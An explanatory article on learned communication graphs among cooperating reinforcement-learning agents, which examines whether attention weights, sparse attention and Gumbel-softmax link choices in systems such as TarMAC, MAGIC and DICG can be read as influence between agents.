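# Learned communication graphs among cooperating agents, and whether they can be interpreted

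## What is a communication graph, and what would it mean to read one?

A communication graph shows a team of agents, which here are computer programs that observe their surroundings and choose actions. Each agent is a node, and arrows run from the agents that send messages to the agents that receive them. Many such graphs come from multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn by trial and error, usually to earn a reward that the whole team shares. Designers often let training determine who sends messages to whom, and can then draw the resulting pattern. It is hard to know whether that graph can be read as a record of which agents depend on which, partly because researchers don't all mean the same thing by an arrow.

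### Cars that cannot see one another

Traffic Junction, a small driving game introduced in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation* (Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus, 2016), makes the problem concrete. The game takes place at a four-way crossing on a 14 by 14 grid. New cars enter at random from the four sides, with at most ten on the grid at once, and each follows one of three routes. At every time step a car can either gas, which moves it one cell along its route, or brake, which keeps it where it is. If two cars are in the same cell, they have collided and the team loses 10 points. To discourage cars from never moving, the team also loses 0.01 points per car at every step for each step since that car arrived. A car that stood still for a whole 40-step episode would lose the team only 8.2 points, less than a single collision. An episode with even one collision counts as a failure.

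In the original game, each car observes only the three-by-three block of cells around it, so it can't see a car on the crossing road until that car is one cell away. But the cars can send messages to one another, and because they all receive the same reward regardless of what each contributed, none has a reason to hide information.

*Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks* (Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar, 2018) made the game harder by removing the cars' remaining sight, so each car knows only its own position. On the easy version, where two one-way roads cross, teams without messages completed about 30% of episodes without a crash, while teams with messages completed 93%. *Learning to Cooperate and Communicate Over Imperfect Channels* (2023) also reports about 30% for teams without messages, from a new set of runs. The gap of about 63 points is strong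 evidence that messages matter to the team, but it doesn't show which message mattered to which car at which moment. We would want a graph to show that.

### Messages, links and the table behind the drawing

A message in these systems is a list of numbers, and nobody decides beforehand what the numbers stand for. *TarMAC* (Das, Gervet and colleagues, 2018) normally gave its agents 32 numbers per message, but on a hard version of Traffic Junction they did almost as well with one number as with 64. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to understand a team by deciphering its messages. The pattern of who sends to whom looks easier to read.

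Behind every drawn graph there is a table, the adjacency matrix. Niu, Paleja and Gombolay (2021), in *Multi-Agent Graph-Attention Communication and Teaming*, write g_ij = 1 if agent j sends a message to agent i, and g_ij = 0 if it does not. Each row therefore belongs to a receiver and each column to a sender. Take three cars. Car 1 is about to enter the crossing and receives messages from both of the others, car 3 receives one from car 1, and car 2 receives nothing:

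| | from car 1 | from car 2 | from car 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **to car 1** | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **to car 2** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **to car 3** | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Papers differ in how they order the two indices, so the order is worth checking in each one. *A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Network-Based Communication* (Cuzin-Rambaud, Matignon and Morge, 2026) puts the sender first. Under that convention, every arrow in the same table would be reversed, and car 1 would be sending messages to both other cars.

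The diagonal is zero here, but Niu and colleagues also allow an agent a link to itself, which means that it combines its own message with the others. Three agents have six possible links between them, and so 64 possible graphs. Twenty cars, the most that the hard version of Traffic Junction allows at once, have 380 possible links at every time step.

A static graph stays the same while the team acts. A dynamic graph can change at every time step, because the system recomputes it each time. In Traffic Junction a graph can hardly be static, since cars come and go. A dynamic graph need not be learned. *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wittner, 2026) distinguishes graphs that a designer fixes in advance, graphs determined by distance, and graphs produced by training. A graph determined by distance changes as the agents move, without any learning. Sukhbaatar and colleagues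 used the term "dynamic graph" in 2016 for a variant of this kind, in which a car received messages only from cars within a certain range. Some teams also exchange several rounds of messages before each action, and the system of Niu and colleagues can compute a new graph for each round, so a single time step may have two or three different graphs.

### Training with everything, acting on less

Most of these teams learn under one set of conditions and act under another, an approach usually called centralised training for decentralised execution. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines this broadly, allowing training to use any information or coordination that the agents will lack when they act. Training normally happens in a simulator, where the full state of the world is available.

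The system of Das and colleagues shows how this works. At each time step an agent's network takes in what the agent observes, together with the combined messages that the team sent at the previous step. It updates an internal state h_i, and from that state it produces a probability for each action and a new outgoing message. During training there is also a critic, a separate network that takes in the internal states and actions of all N agents and estimates how much reward the team can still expect, written Q(h_1, …, h_N, a_1, …, a_N). The training rule then adjusts each agent's parameters θ_i in the direction

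E[ ∇ log π(a_i | h_i) · Q(h_1, …, h_N, a_1, …, a_N) ],

where π(a_i | h_i) is the probability that agent i gave to the action it took. In words, actions that the critic rates highly become more likely. Because the messages are continuous numbers, the correction also runs backwards from the receiver's action through the message into the sender's network, and in this way senders learn what to send. After training the critic goes, and each agent acts on its own observations and the messages it receives.

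Two features of this procedure matter for reading the graph. The first is that training uses only the task reward, which does not require a link to reflect a real dependence between two agents. Unless the designer penalizes messages, nothing removes a link that neither helps nor hurts. The second is where the graph is computed. Cuzin-Rambaud and colleagues separate methods in which nearby agents exchange messages directly from methods with a proxy, a central node that collects every agent's messages and handles communication for the team. Niu and colleagues' system uses a proxy even while the team is acting. The survey calls this a strong constraint because every agent needs a perfect connection to the centre, which may be realistic in a warehouse but is much less so for a fleet of drones.

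### From broadcasts to targeted messages

The methods that set the pattern differ in how they fill in the table. In CommNet (Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2016), every agent broadcasts to every other and receives the plain average of what the others sent, so every cell off the diagonal holds a 1 and no receiver can favour one sender. IC3Net (Singh and colleagues, 2018) adds a gate that lets each agent either send or stay silent at each step. A closed gate silences the agent toward everyone, so it empties a whole column. TarMAC (Das and colleagues) targets messages by having the sender attach a signature, which each receiver compares with its own query. The closer the match, the more of the message gets through, so every cell holds its own fraction. By 2021, Niu and colleagues were training a separate yes-or-no choice for each cell. The older methods are still used as baselines. Kaman (2026),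 in *When to Communicate*, calls the IC3Net gate a black box, arguing that reward alone trains it and that nothing in it explicitly represents why a message should go out at a given moment.

### The usual test tasks

Several test beds besides Traffic Junction are common. In Predator-Prey, several predators with a short field of view search a grid for stationary prey, and the score is the number of steps until all of them have reached it. The popular "mixed" version rewards each predator only for its own arrival, so the reward is not strictly shared. Google Research Football is a simulated three-dimensional football game. Niu and colleagues use a short drill from it in which three attackers face a defender and a goalkeeper, with a reward only for a goal. Combat scenarios from the strategy game StarCraft put a squad of units with limited sight against an enemy squad, such as ten marines against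 three zealots in the experiments of Singh and colleagues.

VMAS is a simulator for teams of robots. *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Kailas, Jain and Ravichandar, 2025) uses three of its tasks, with teams of three to five robots. In the first, each robot must reach its own goal without sensing the others. In the second, the team must pass in formation through a narrow gap in a wall. In the third, the robots must find a landmark, which counts as found only when two of them converge on it.

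How much a team needs its messages varies a good deal between these tasks. In the StarCraft fight of Singh and colleagues, units with no communication won about 75% of the time, against 87% for IC3Net, so a link in that game could easily contribute nothing. Niu and colleagues remark that the attackers in their football drill could in effect observe the complete state of play, yet a team with learned links scored in 98% of attempts, against 91% for the same system with every link switched on. The messages can hardly have told the receivers about anything they couldn't already see. Perhaps they carried intentions, but we can't tell from success rates alone.

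The same name can also refer to different games, so results can be compared safely only within a single paper. On easy Traffic Junction, Das and colleagues measured about 85% success without messages when cars could see the three-by-three block around them, compared with 30% for blind cars. On the medium version, CommNet scored 54% in the experiments of Singh and colleagues and 97% in those of Niu and colleagues.

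### Four things an arrow may mean

Suppose a graph has an arrow from car 2 to car 1 at time step 12. The arrow may record a *permission*, meaning that car 2 was able to send to car 1 because the two were in range or because the designer connected them. Wittner uses links in this sense. The arrow may instead record a *transmission*, meaning that car 2 did send something, as g_ij = 1 does for Niu and colleagues. It may record a *weight*, the share between 0 and 1 that car 1 gave to car 2's message when combining all the messages it had received. Or it may record *influence*, meaning that car 1 would have behaved differently if the message had been missing or had contained something else. Cuzin-Rambaud and colleagues use this strongest sense in their definition of a graph, where an edge "represents the influence of the source over the target".

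People who want to read a communication graph nearly always want to know about influence. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, mention fault detection and trust as reasons for wanting to understand what agents send each other, and Kailas and colleagues hope that users could debug a team by comparing its coordination with what they expected. All these purposes require knowing what changed an agent's behaviour. The design specifies permission, and the logs record transmission and weight, but neither shows influence, which depends on how what car 1 did differs from what it would otherwise have done. The interpretability question is whether one can infer influence from permission, transmission or weight.

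Reading a communication graph can go wrong at every step. On Traffic Junction, Singh and colleagues fixed every gate open and Niu and colleagues let all the cars communicate, in both cases to speed up training. A graph of who transmitted to whom in those experiments is complete at every moment, so every car looks the same in it. A transmission can also contain very little. When Sukhbaatar and colleagues examined the vectors that CommNet cars broadcast, most were close to zero, so an arrow in the graph would often have represented almost no signal.

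Weights look more promising, since they differ from sender to sender. Das and colleagues present theirs as interpretable, a way to inspect which agent is communicating what and to whom. But a weight doesn't measure how much a message affects the receiver's action. A receiver's weights sum to 1, so each is only a share, and if car 1 has a single message to combine, that message gets a weight of 1 even if it is worthless. Car 1 may also give 0.8 to car 2's message and then brake, when it would have braked anyway. A message with a small weight may contain large numbers and tip a close decision between gas and brake.

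Studies of how agents develop their own signals had already met the same problem. Lowe and colleagues distinguish positive signalling, where a message is related to what its sender observes or does, from positive listening, where a message changes what the receiver does. In simple two-player games, they found agents whose messages gave information about their next move but had no effect on the other player. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) makes the general point that a receiver may ignore even an informative message. *Emergent Language* (2024), a later taxonomy, uses "listening" more broadly, counting a receiver as listening even if it processes a message and then disregards it. By that definition, an agent can listen to a message and give it weight without being influenced by it.

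A missing arrow also doesn't mean that one car had no effect on another. If the cars exchange two rounds of messages before acting, car 3 can affect car 1 through car 2, with no link from car 3 to car 1 in either table. Car 1 also has a memory, so it may brake at step 12 because of something car 3 sent at step 9. Where cars have some sight, car 3 can affect car 1 without sending anything, by braking, because car 1 can see that it has not moved.

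## How does an agent combine the messages it receives?

A car in Traffic Junction may receive one message or nineteen, but the network that chooses its action takes an input of fixed size. The agent therefore has to combine its messages into a single vector, a step called aggregation. This step also produces the weights that people draw on communication graphs. Many systems aggregate with a graph neural network (GNN), in which each node updates its state from the states of the nodes linked to it. GNNs suit teams because the same formula works for any number of senders, in any order.

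### One round, step by step

Each agent starts the round with an internal state h, updated from what it has just observed, and each sender j computes a message m_j from its own state. The receiver i gives each incoming message a weight, adds up the weighted messages to get one vector c_i, and combines c_i with its own state to get a new state h_i', from which it chooses an action. In short,

h_i' = f( h_i , AGG{ m_j : g_ij = 1 } ),

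where AGG is the aggregation and f is a small network. Brody, Alon and Yahav (2021), in *How Attentive are Graph Attention Networks?*, remark that these two choices are most of what distinguishes one type of GNN from another.

In TarMAC, the system of Das and colleagues, messages arrive one time step after they are sent, so a weight at step 12 refers to a message from step 11. A reader of the graph could wrongly assume that the message was sent at step 12.

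### Weights fixed by the links

The simplest aggregation is CommNet's plain average, c_i = (1/N) Σ_j v_j, where v_j is the content that sender j sends. *Minimizing Communication while Maximizing Performance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses a version in which N is the size of the whole team and a missing message counts as a vector of zeros. If two agents in a team of ten send the same message, the receiver gets a vector with twice the magnitude it would have if only one had sent it. An average over only the messages that arrived would be the same in both cases.

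The graph convolution that Thomas Kipf and Max Welling published in 2017 weights each sender by how many links it has:

h_i' = σ( Σ_j W h_j / √(d_i d_j) ).

Here W is a learned matrix, σ is a simple nonlinear function, and the sum runs over node i and every node linked to it. The degree d is a node's number of links, plus one for itself. For a receiver of degree 3, a sender of degree 3 gets a weight of 1/3 and a sender of degree 12 gets 1/6, regardless of what they send. The weights in both formulas follow from the pattern of links, so drawing them on the graph adds no information.

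### Weights computed from the messages

Attention makes the weight depend on the sender's and receiver's states. In TarMAC, the sender's signature k_j and the receiver's query q_i are lists of 16 numbers, each computed from that agent's state, and v_j is the content of the message. Then

e_ij = q_i · k_j / √16,

α_ij = exp(e_ij) / Σ_n exp(e_in),

c_i = Σ_j α_ij v_j.

The dot product in the first line measures how well the signature and query match, and the division keeps the scores from growing with the length of the lists. The softmax in the second line turns the scores into positive shares that sum to 1. A signature does not have to name a particular receiver. For example, Das and colleagues describe a message for cars travelling from west to east, rather than for "car 2".

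An agent also weighs its own message, so if a drawing leaves out the links from agents to themselves, the weights shown for a receiver can add up to much less than 1. Das and colleagues found that including an agent's own message helped, especially when the agent had already reached its goal and only had to stay there.

Suppose that senders A, B and C get scores of 2, 1 and 0 from some receiver. The exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which add up to 11.107, and dividing by that total gives the first row of this table:

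| | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **all three send** | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| **B's link is cut** | 0.881 | none | 0.119 |
| **zeros replace B's message** | 0.787 | 0.107 | 0.107 |

Cutting B's link raises the weights of A and C, even though their messages are the same. The ratio between the two weights doesn't change, so A still gets about 7.4 times the weight of C. If A's weight rises from 0.665 to 0.881 between two time steps, those numbers alone don't show whether A's message became more relevant or B's link was cut.

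The last row shows how much can depend on a programming detail. *Minimizing Communication while Maximizing Performance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* also fills in missing TarMAC messages with zeros. If the zeros replace the signature as well, B gets a score of 0 and keeps a share of 0.107 despite sending nothing, the same share as C, which did send a message.

*Toward Goal-Oriented Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), an overview, describes attention as making communication flows interpretable. Attention weights show how one receiver divided its attention among the senders it had at one moment. To compare weights between moments or between receivers, we also need to know which agents were sending.

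### Why every receiver can end up with the same ranking

Graph attention networks (GATs), which Petar Veličković and colleagues introduced in 2018, compute the score in another way. A GAT has no separate signature and query. It multiplies both agents' states by the same matrix W, lays the results end to end (written ‖), and takes the dot product with a learned vector a:

e_ij = LeakyReLU( aᵀ [ W h_i ‖ W h_j ] ).

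LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a small constant, typically 0.2. The softmax then gives α_ij as before, and the new state is h_i' = σ( Σ_j α_ij W h_j ).

The formula looks as if each receiver could have its own favourite senders, but Brody and colleagues proved that it can't. The vector a splits into a half that meets the receiver's state, a_1, and a half that meets the sender's, a_2. The score is therefore

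e_ij = LeakyReLU( r_i + s_j ), with r_i = a_1ᵀ W h_i and s_j = a_2ᵀ W h_j.

For any one receiver, r_i is the same for every sender, so adding it to each s_j doesn't change their order. LeakyReLU, which always increases, and the softmax also preserve that order. Every receiver therefore ranks the senders the same way, by s_j. Brody and colleagues call this static attention, and use the term dynamic attention for formulas that can give each receiver a different top sender.

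The receiver's term r can change how much the weights differ, but not their order. Suppose s is 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C. With r = 0, the weights are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. With r = 5, the scores are 7, 6 and 5, and the weights are the same because the softmax depends only on differences between scores. With r = −2, the sums are 0, −1 and −2, LeakyReLU turns them into 0, −0.2 and −0.4, and the weights become 0.402, 0.329 and 0.269. These weights are closer together but in the same order.

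Brody and colleagues' correction, GATv2, changes the order of operations:

e_ij = aᵀ LeakyReLU( W [ h_i ‖ h_j ] ).

LeakyReLU now comes between the two learned steps, so they no longer collapse into one sum. Suppose, for example, that each car's state is just the number of the road it is on, and that cars need to listen to others on their own road. W can compute both h_i − h_j and h_j − h_i. Applying LeakyReLU to each and adding the results gives 0.8 times the distance between the road numbers. If a is (−1, −1), the score is the negative of this, so each car ranks senders on its own road first. No choice of a and W in the original formula can do this.

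TarMAC's dot products also let receivers rank senders differently. But Brody and colleagues point out that if three senders' states lie on a straight line, the middle sender can never rank first, because its dot product with any query lies between those of the other two. They consider this harmless in practice, since a node usually chooses among only a few others.

### Reading graphs from systems that use the original form

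*Expressive Attentional Communication Learning using Graph Neural Networks* (Chong, 2024) lists MAGIC, the system of Niu and colleagues, among those that rely on GAT. A separate part of MAGIC chooses the links, and GAT then weighs the messages sent along them. Within one round and one time step, two receivers in such a system can have different top senders only if they have different links. So whenever all the cars receive from all the others, the formula guarantees that they give their heaviest weight to the same car. Training only determines which car that is, and it can change at the next step as the cars' states change. A drawing in which every car gives its heaviest weight to car 4 therefore reveals less about car 4 than it seems to.

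Systems often run several copies of the attention calculation, called heads, side by side, each with its own learned parameters, and join their outputs. The theorem holds for each head separately, so two heads can have different rankings, and a drawing that averages over heads can hide both. Suppose one head has s = 2, 1, 0 for A, B and C, and the other has 0, 1, 2. A receiver with r = 0 in the first head and r = −2 in the second gives A, B and C average weights of 0.467, 0.287 and 0.246. A receiver with those two r values swapped gives 0.246, 0.287 and 0.467. The drawing then shows the two receivers ranking the senders in opposite orders, although each head ranks them the same way for every receiver.

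How much the restriction hurts accuracy depends on the task. Brody and colleagues built one in which half the nodes each hold a letter and a number, and each of the others holds only a letter and must find the matching number. With one head, GAT couldn't fit the training examples at any size they tried. With eight heads it fitted them but did poorly on new ones. GATv2 reached 100% on both with a single head, even with 100 letters. On ordinary benchmarks the gap was often small. In classifying papers in a citation network, for instance, GATv2 got 71.87% accuracy and GAT 71.54%. In some link-prediction tests, a method that averages the neighbours beat both. Brody and colleagues advise that GAT is enough when the problem has one global ranking of important nodes. A car stuck in the middle of a crossing might matter most to every other car, but pairs of cars approaching each other on different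 roads need different rankings.

Those benchmarks don't involve agents, but Chong tested several GNNs in the same communication system on 23 StarCraft combat scenarios. GAT and GATv2 had identical win rates on 15 of them. The largest difference on the rest was about 19 points, on a scenario where results varied so much between training runs that the difference means little. We may therefore be unable to tell from a team's score whether static attention produced its graph, so we have to check the formula.

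### Message-dependent attention among robots

*Message-Aware Graph Attention Networks for Large-Scale Multi-Robot Path Planning* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2020) studies robots that cross a grid with obstacles, each trying to reach its own goal without collisions. A robot sees only its surroundings and can exchange messages only with robots within a fixed radius. It doesn't know which robot sent a message, so the weight has to depend on what the message contains. The score is e_ij = x_i W x_jᵀ, where x_i and x_j are the vectors that the two robots extract from their observations. The score then goes through LeakyReLU and the softmax. Li and colleagues trained the system, MAGAT, to imitate an expert planning algorithm rather than to learn from reward.

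MAGAT clearly beat the same system with the original GAT score. GAT with messages of 128 numbers did only about as well as MAGAT with messages of 16. Li and colleagues attribute this to GAT using one matrix both to compute weights and to transform messages, while MAGAT uses a separate matrix for each. A later theorem by Brody and colleagues suggests another cause, since in MAGAT the receiver's vector can change how the senders are ranked. The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

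The advantage over a GNN without attention was less steady. With 100 robots on a 65 by 65 grid, all the robots reached their goals in the following shares of cases:

| Numbers per message | With attention | Without attention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 128 | 91% | 83% |
| 64 | 85% | 78% |
| 32 | 81% | 82% |
| 16 | 78% | 77% |

When messages shrank, the attention version lost 13 points here and the plain version lost 6, although Li and colleagues write that attention suffers less from smaller messages. Attention seems to have helped only when the messages contained enough to choose between. Its results with larger teams were more impressive. A MAGAT version with four heads, trained with 10 robots on a 20 by 20 grid, brought all 1,000 robots on a 200 by 200 grid to their goals in more than 80% of cases. It took about 21 minutes per case, while the expert algorithm took more than nine hours.

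### What a weighted average loses

Because attention weights sum to 1, the receiver can't tell from the weighted sum how many messages it received. If three teammates send the same message reporting an enemy on the left, each copy gets a weight of 1/3, and the sum is the same vector as if only one had sent it. Chong proved that, for any scoring function, the sum stays the same if the receiver's state is the same and the different messages arrive in the same proportions.

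As a remedy, Chong proposed either multiplying the weighted average by the number of senders or adding the plain sum of the messages to it. The resulting network, GAIN, can distinguish cases that an ordinary attention average confuses. In the StarCraft tests, Chong used the simplest form of the second option, c_i = Σ_j α_ij h_j + Σ_j h_j, which gives each message a coefficient of 1 + α_ij. In the running example, A, B and C have attention weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, so their coefficients are 1.665, 1.245 and 1.090. In a drawing of the weights, A would appear to matter about seven times as much as C, but its coefficient in the sum is only about one and a half times as large.

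The evidence that GAIN helps a team is thin. In Chong's system, GAIN and four other GNNs all won every game on 13 of the 23 scenarios, and their results were close on most of the rest. The exception was three Stalkers against five Zealots, where GAIN won 92.5% of games and the next best GNNs won 40.6%. But CommNet, an older method that averages messages, won 100% there in a different architecture. Chong also scored each run by its best win rate and averaged these over five runs, which inflates the scores of methods whose results vary a lot.

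### Several rounds

Most of these systems can repeat the whole procedure before the agents act. In TarMAC, the receiver folds what it has combined into its state,

h_i' = tanh( W [ c_i ‖ h_i ] ),

and then computes a new signature, query and content from h_i' for the next round. This is how car 3 can affect car 1 through car 2: by the second round, car 2's state already contains something from car 3. In a GNN each layer corresponds to one round, and with K rounds an agent can draw on others up to K links away. *Learning Multi-Agent Coordination through Connectivity-driven Communication* (2020) describes this longer reach as the purpose of the multi-round system GraphComm.

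MAGAT's general formula makes the relaying explicit:

X' = Σ_k (E ⊙ S)^k X A_k,

where X holds one row of numbers per robot, S is the adjacency matrix, E holds the attention weights, ⊙ multiplies the two tables cell by cell, and each A_k is a learned matrix. For k = 2 the weights multiply along each path. If car 1 gives car 2 a weight of 0.6 and car 2 gives car 3 a weight of 0.5, then 0.30 of car 3's vector reaches car 1 by that path, and the cell for a link from car 3 to car 1 is still empty. (Li and colleagues' own experiments stopped at one exchange.) In TarMAC this product is only a rough guide, because car 2 passes on its own updated state, in which car 3's message has gone through tanh and mixed with everything else car 2 knew.

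*Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Under Constrained Communications* (Shaik, Wang and Smereka, 2026) describes a system that relies entirely on relaying. Its agents communicate only with neighbours, even during training, and use several rounds to estimate what the whole team observes. The method assumes that a path connects every pair of agents. In a line of ten agents, information would need nine rounds to travel from one end to the other. On StarCraft, Google Research Football and a simulated robotics benchmark, the system outperformed strong methods that use global information in training. It uses the GATv2 score, and each agent keeps its own a and W, which it repeatedly averages with its neighbours' versions during training. With separate parameters, even the original GAT could rank senders differently for each receiver, since each receiver would compute s_j in its own way.

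### Weights that need a second look

Newer systems often have more than one set of weights. *SACHI* (2026) first applies a soft-attention filter that strengthens or weakens links across the whole team. Graph transformer layers then weigh the messages again, separately for each receiver. A drawing of either set alone would show only part of how much a message counted. *MDGAM-Based Cooperative Task Scheduling for Communication-Constrained Distributed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) updates the links as well as the nodes, so facts about a pair of nodes, such as the travel distance between them, also affect the result. Its nodes include tasks and depots as well as agents, so many of its links don't represent messages.

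The formula for the weights is worth checking because similar methods can normalize them differently. *Graph Convolutional Value Decomposition in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Naderializadeh, Hung and colleagues, 2020) tests a method called GraphMIX on StarCraft. Like TarMAC, GraphMIX computes weights from queries, keys and a softmax, but it applies the softmax over the receivers, so the weights on each sender's outgoing links sum to 1. The GNN that uses these weights exists only during training, when it combines the agents' separate estimates of future reward into one estimate for the team. After training, the agents act on their own observations and send each other no messages, so a weight of 0.8 on a link reflects how training divided credit for the reward.

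## How does training decide which links to use at each moment?

The formulas so far take the links as given and compute how much each incoming message counts. In a dynamic graph, the system also has to choose the links at every time step, and training has to be able to improve those choices. Trying every possible graph is infeasible, because the 380 possible links among twenty cars allow more than 10^114 graphs. Neural networks normally learn by backpropagation, which computes how a small change in each internal number would change the result, but a link that is either present or absent can't change by a small amount.

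Researchers have found three main ways around this. They can keep every link and treat the attention weights as the graph. They can replace softmax with a function that gives some senders a weight of exactly zero. Or they can make a yes-or-no choice for each link and train it with an approximate gradient.

### Attention weights as the graph

Li, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Implicit Coordination Graphs for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, avoided yes-or-no links because they are hard to train through. (This is a different Li from the one behind MAGAT.) Their system, DICG, encodes each agent's observation as a vector e_i, scores every pair of agents with e_iᵀ W e_j, and applies softmax to get weights that sum to 1 for each receiver. It then puts the table of weights, M, where a GNN would normally have the adjacency matrix:

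H' = σ( M H W_c ).

H has one row per agent, and W_c is a learned matrix. This is Kipf and Welling's graph convolution, except that the weights are learned instead of computed from the number of links. Softmax never returns zero, so every agent is linked to every other at every step, and a drawing of the graph can only show some links as thicker than others.

DICG comes in two versions. In DICG-CE, the combined vectors go to the agents' policies, so the agents need full communication while they act. In DICG-DE, the vectors go only to the critic, so after training the agents act without exchanging messages. On hard Traffic Junction, DICG-DE completed 82.2% of episodes without a crash and DICG-CE completed 22.8%. A team trained with an ordinary critic, which received all the observations side by side, completed 69.4%.

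Li and colleagues also replaced the learned weights in DICG-DE with equal ones, and its success rate fell to 72.0%. This is decent evidence that the learned weights matter, although the success rate with them varied by about 6 points across five training runs. But they matter to the critic, so a large weight from car 2 to car 1 shows how training combined the cars' observations, even though car 1 receives nothing from car 2 when it acts.

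The weights varied with the task. In a hunting game with eight predators, a capture needed at least two of them, and a predator that tried alone lost points for the team. As this penalty grew, predators gave more weight to teammates farther away, which fits a greater need to gather before attacking. In another test, a classifier predicted one agent's next action from a different agent's vector. It was more accurate with the vectors that DICG had combined than with the original ones, so the combined vectors held more information about teammates. Neither result shows that a particular weight changed a particular action.

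### Why softmax can't drop a sender

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Agent Game Abstraction via Graph Attention Neural Network*, argued that softmax alone can't identify which agents are irrelevant. Its weights are relative, so each depends on the scores of all the other senders. It also gives every irrelevant sender a small weight, which leaves less for the few that matter.

Suppose a car receives 19 messages. The message from the car about to hit it gets a score of 2, and the other 18 get 0. The important message then has a weight of 0.291, and the 18 irrelevant ones share the remaining 0.709. Training can mostly fix this by lowering the irrelevant scores. If they fall to −5, the important message's weight rises to 0.984.

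Softmax weights always sum to 1, whatever the scores, even if none of the 19 messages matters. TarMAC and DICG partly avoid this problem by including an agent's own vector among the options, so an agent can give nearly all the weight to itself. Without that option, a receiver with nothing useful to read still shows links that look as strong as any others.

### Weights that can be exactly zero

Sun, Shen and How (2020), in *Scaling Up Multiagent Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Systems*, wanted to remove irrelevant links completely. They started from sparsemax, an alternative to softmax that can return exact zeros, which Martins and Astudillo (2016) introduced in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*. They rejected the more obvious method of keeping the k highest scores and deleting the rest, because the cut-off isn't differentiable.

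Sparsemax subtracts the same threshold from every score and replaces negative results with zero, choosing the threshold so that the weights sum to 1. For scores of 1.5, 1 and 0, the threshold is 0.75 and the weights are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Softmax would give 0.547, 0.331 and 0.122. *Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2019) explains that the two functions solve optimization problems that differ only in a term that controls how spread out the weights are.

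Sun and colleagues generalized this to

y = the point nearest to γ G(x) among all lists of non-negative weights that sum to 1,

where x is the list of scores, G is a small learned network and γ is a learned number. They built G so that a higher score can never lead to a lower weight. If G leaves the scores alone, the formula is sparsemax with an adjustable scale. For the running example, with scores of 2, 1 and 0 for senders A, B and C, it gives:

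| γ | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **1** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **0.5** | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **0.25** | 0.583 | 0.333 | 0.083 |

The zeros in this table are relative too, so a zero does not show that a message is irrelevant. In the first row, B gets a weight of 0 only because A outscored it by enough. If someone cuts A's link, B gets a weight of 1 with the same message and the same score. The weights still sum to 1, so some sender always gets weight.

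The zeros also affect learning. In the middle row, C's score is well below the threshold, so a small change in it changes none of the weights, and backpropagation doesn't correct it. C can regain a nonzero weight only if other changes in the network lift its score above the threshold.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots. Thirty had to cover a set of landmarks, twenty had to split into two groups and form two pentagons, and two teams of ten played a ball game. On the two cooperative tasks, sparse attention earned more reward in fewer episodes than dense attention and succeeded more often. In the ball game, its red team won 41 of 100 matches against the other methods' blue teams and drew the rest. Its blue team won 1, lost 16 and drew 83, but blue teams hardly ever won, so the game seems to favour red. In the pentagon task, the learned graph had very few links between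 groups and a star-like pattern within each.

### Why a yes-or-no choice blocks gradients

Suppose a network computes a probability of 0.70 for a link and the system rounds it to 1. If training changes the probability to 0.71, the link is still 1, so the derivative is zero. Backpropagation multiplies the derivatives along the path from the receiver's action back to the probability, so one zero makes the whole product zero and the probability gets no correction. Sampling the link instead of rounding doesn't help, because a random draw isn't a smooth function of the probability.

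One method, REINFORCE, treats each link as an action and makes it more likely whenever the team then does well. It needs no derivative of the choice, and its corrections are right on average, but they are very noisy because each yes-or-no choice gets credit for everything that happened afterwards. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, note that the variance grows in proportion to the number of values in the sample, which is a problem for a team with 380 links. Singh and colleagues trained the IC3Net gate this way, and Kaman reports that its communication patterns were unstable during training.

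### Gumbel-softmax, step by step

Jang and colleagues found a way to move the randomness out of the gradient's path. For one possible link, the network might give "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" a probability of 0.3.

1. Draw a random number u between 0 and 1 for each option, and convert it into noise with −log(−log u). If u is 0.4 for yes and 0.6 for no, the noise is 0.087 and 0.672.
2. Add the logarithm of each option's probability, which is −0.357 for yes and −1.204 for no. The totals are −0.269 and −0.532.
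3. Choose the option with the larger total. Here that is yes, so g_ij = 1. Over many draws this procedure chooses yes exactly 70% of the time.
4. For the gradient, replace "choose the larger" with a softmax over the totals, after dividing each by a temperature τ. At τ = 1 this gives yes a soft value of 0.565, and at τ = 0.1 it gives 0.933.

The soft value changes smoothly with the probability, because the noise is now just a number that the calculation adds. In the straight-through version, the receiver uses the hard 1 or 0 from step 3, while backpropagation uses the slope of the soft value from step 4. The correction is slightly wrong because it comes from a function that the receiver never used.

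The temperature controls a trade-off. The table below compares the draw above with another, where u is 0.2 for yes and 0.8 for no, which gives the answer no. The slope is how much the soft value would rise per unit increase in the link's log-odds, which are log(0.7/0.3) here.

| τ | soft value, "yes" draw | slope | soft value, "no" draw | slope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **1** | 0.565 | 0.25 | 0.244 | 0.18 |
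| **0.5** | 0.629 | 0.47 | 0.095 | 0.17 |
| **0.1** | 0.933 | 0.63 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 |

At a temperature of 1, the soft values are far from 1 and 0, but the two draws produce corrections of similar size. At 0.1, the soft values are close to the real choices, but one correction is thousands of times larger than the other. Jang and colleagues therefore start at a high temperature and lower it during training. *Beyond ReinMax* (2026) describes the same trade-off, with a smaller temperature reducing bias and increasing variance.

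If a system keeps sampling links while it acts, a link with a probability of 0.7 will be missing from about three in ten graphs sampled in exactly the same situation, so the probabilities are more informative than a single sampled graph.

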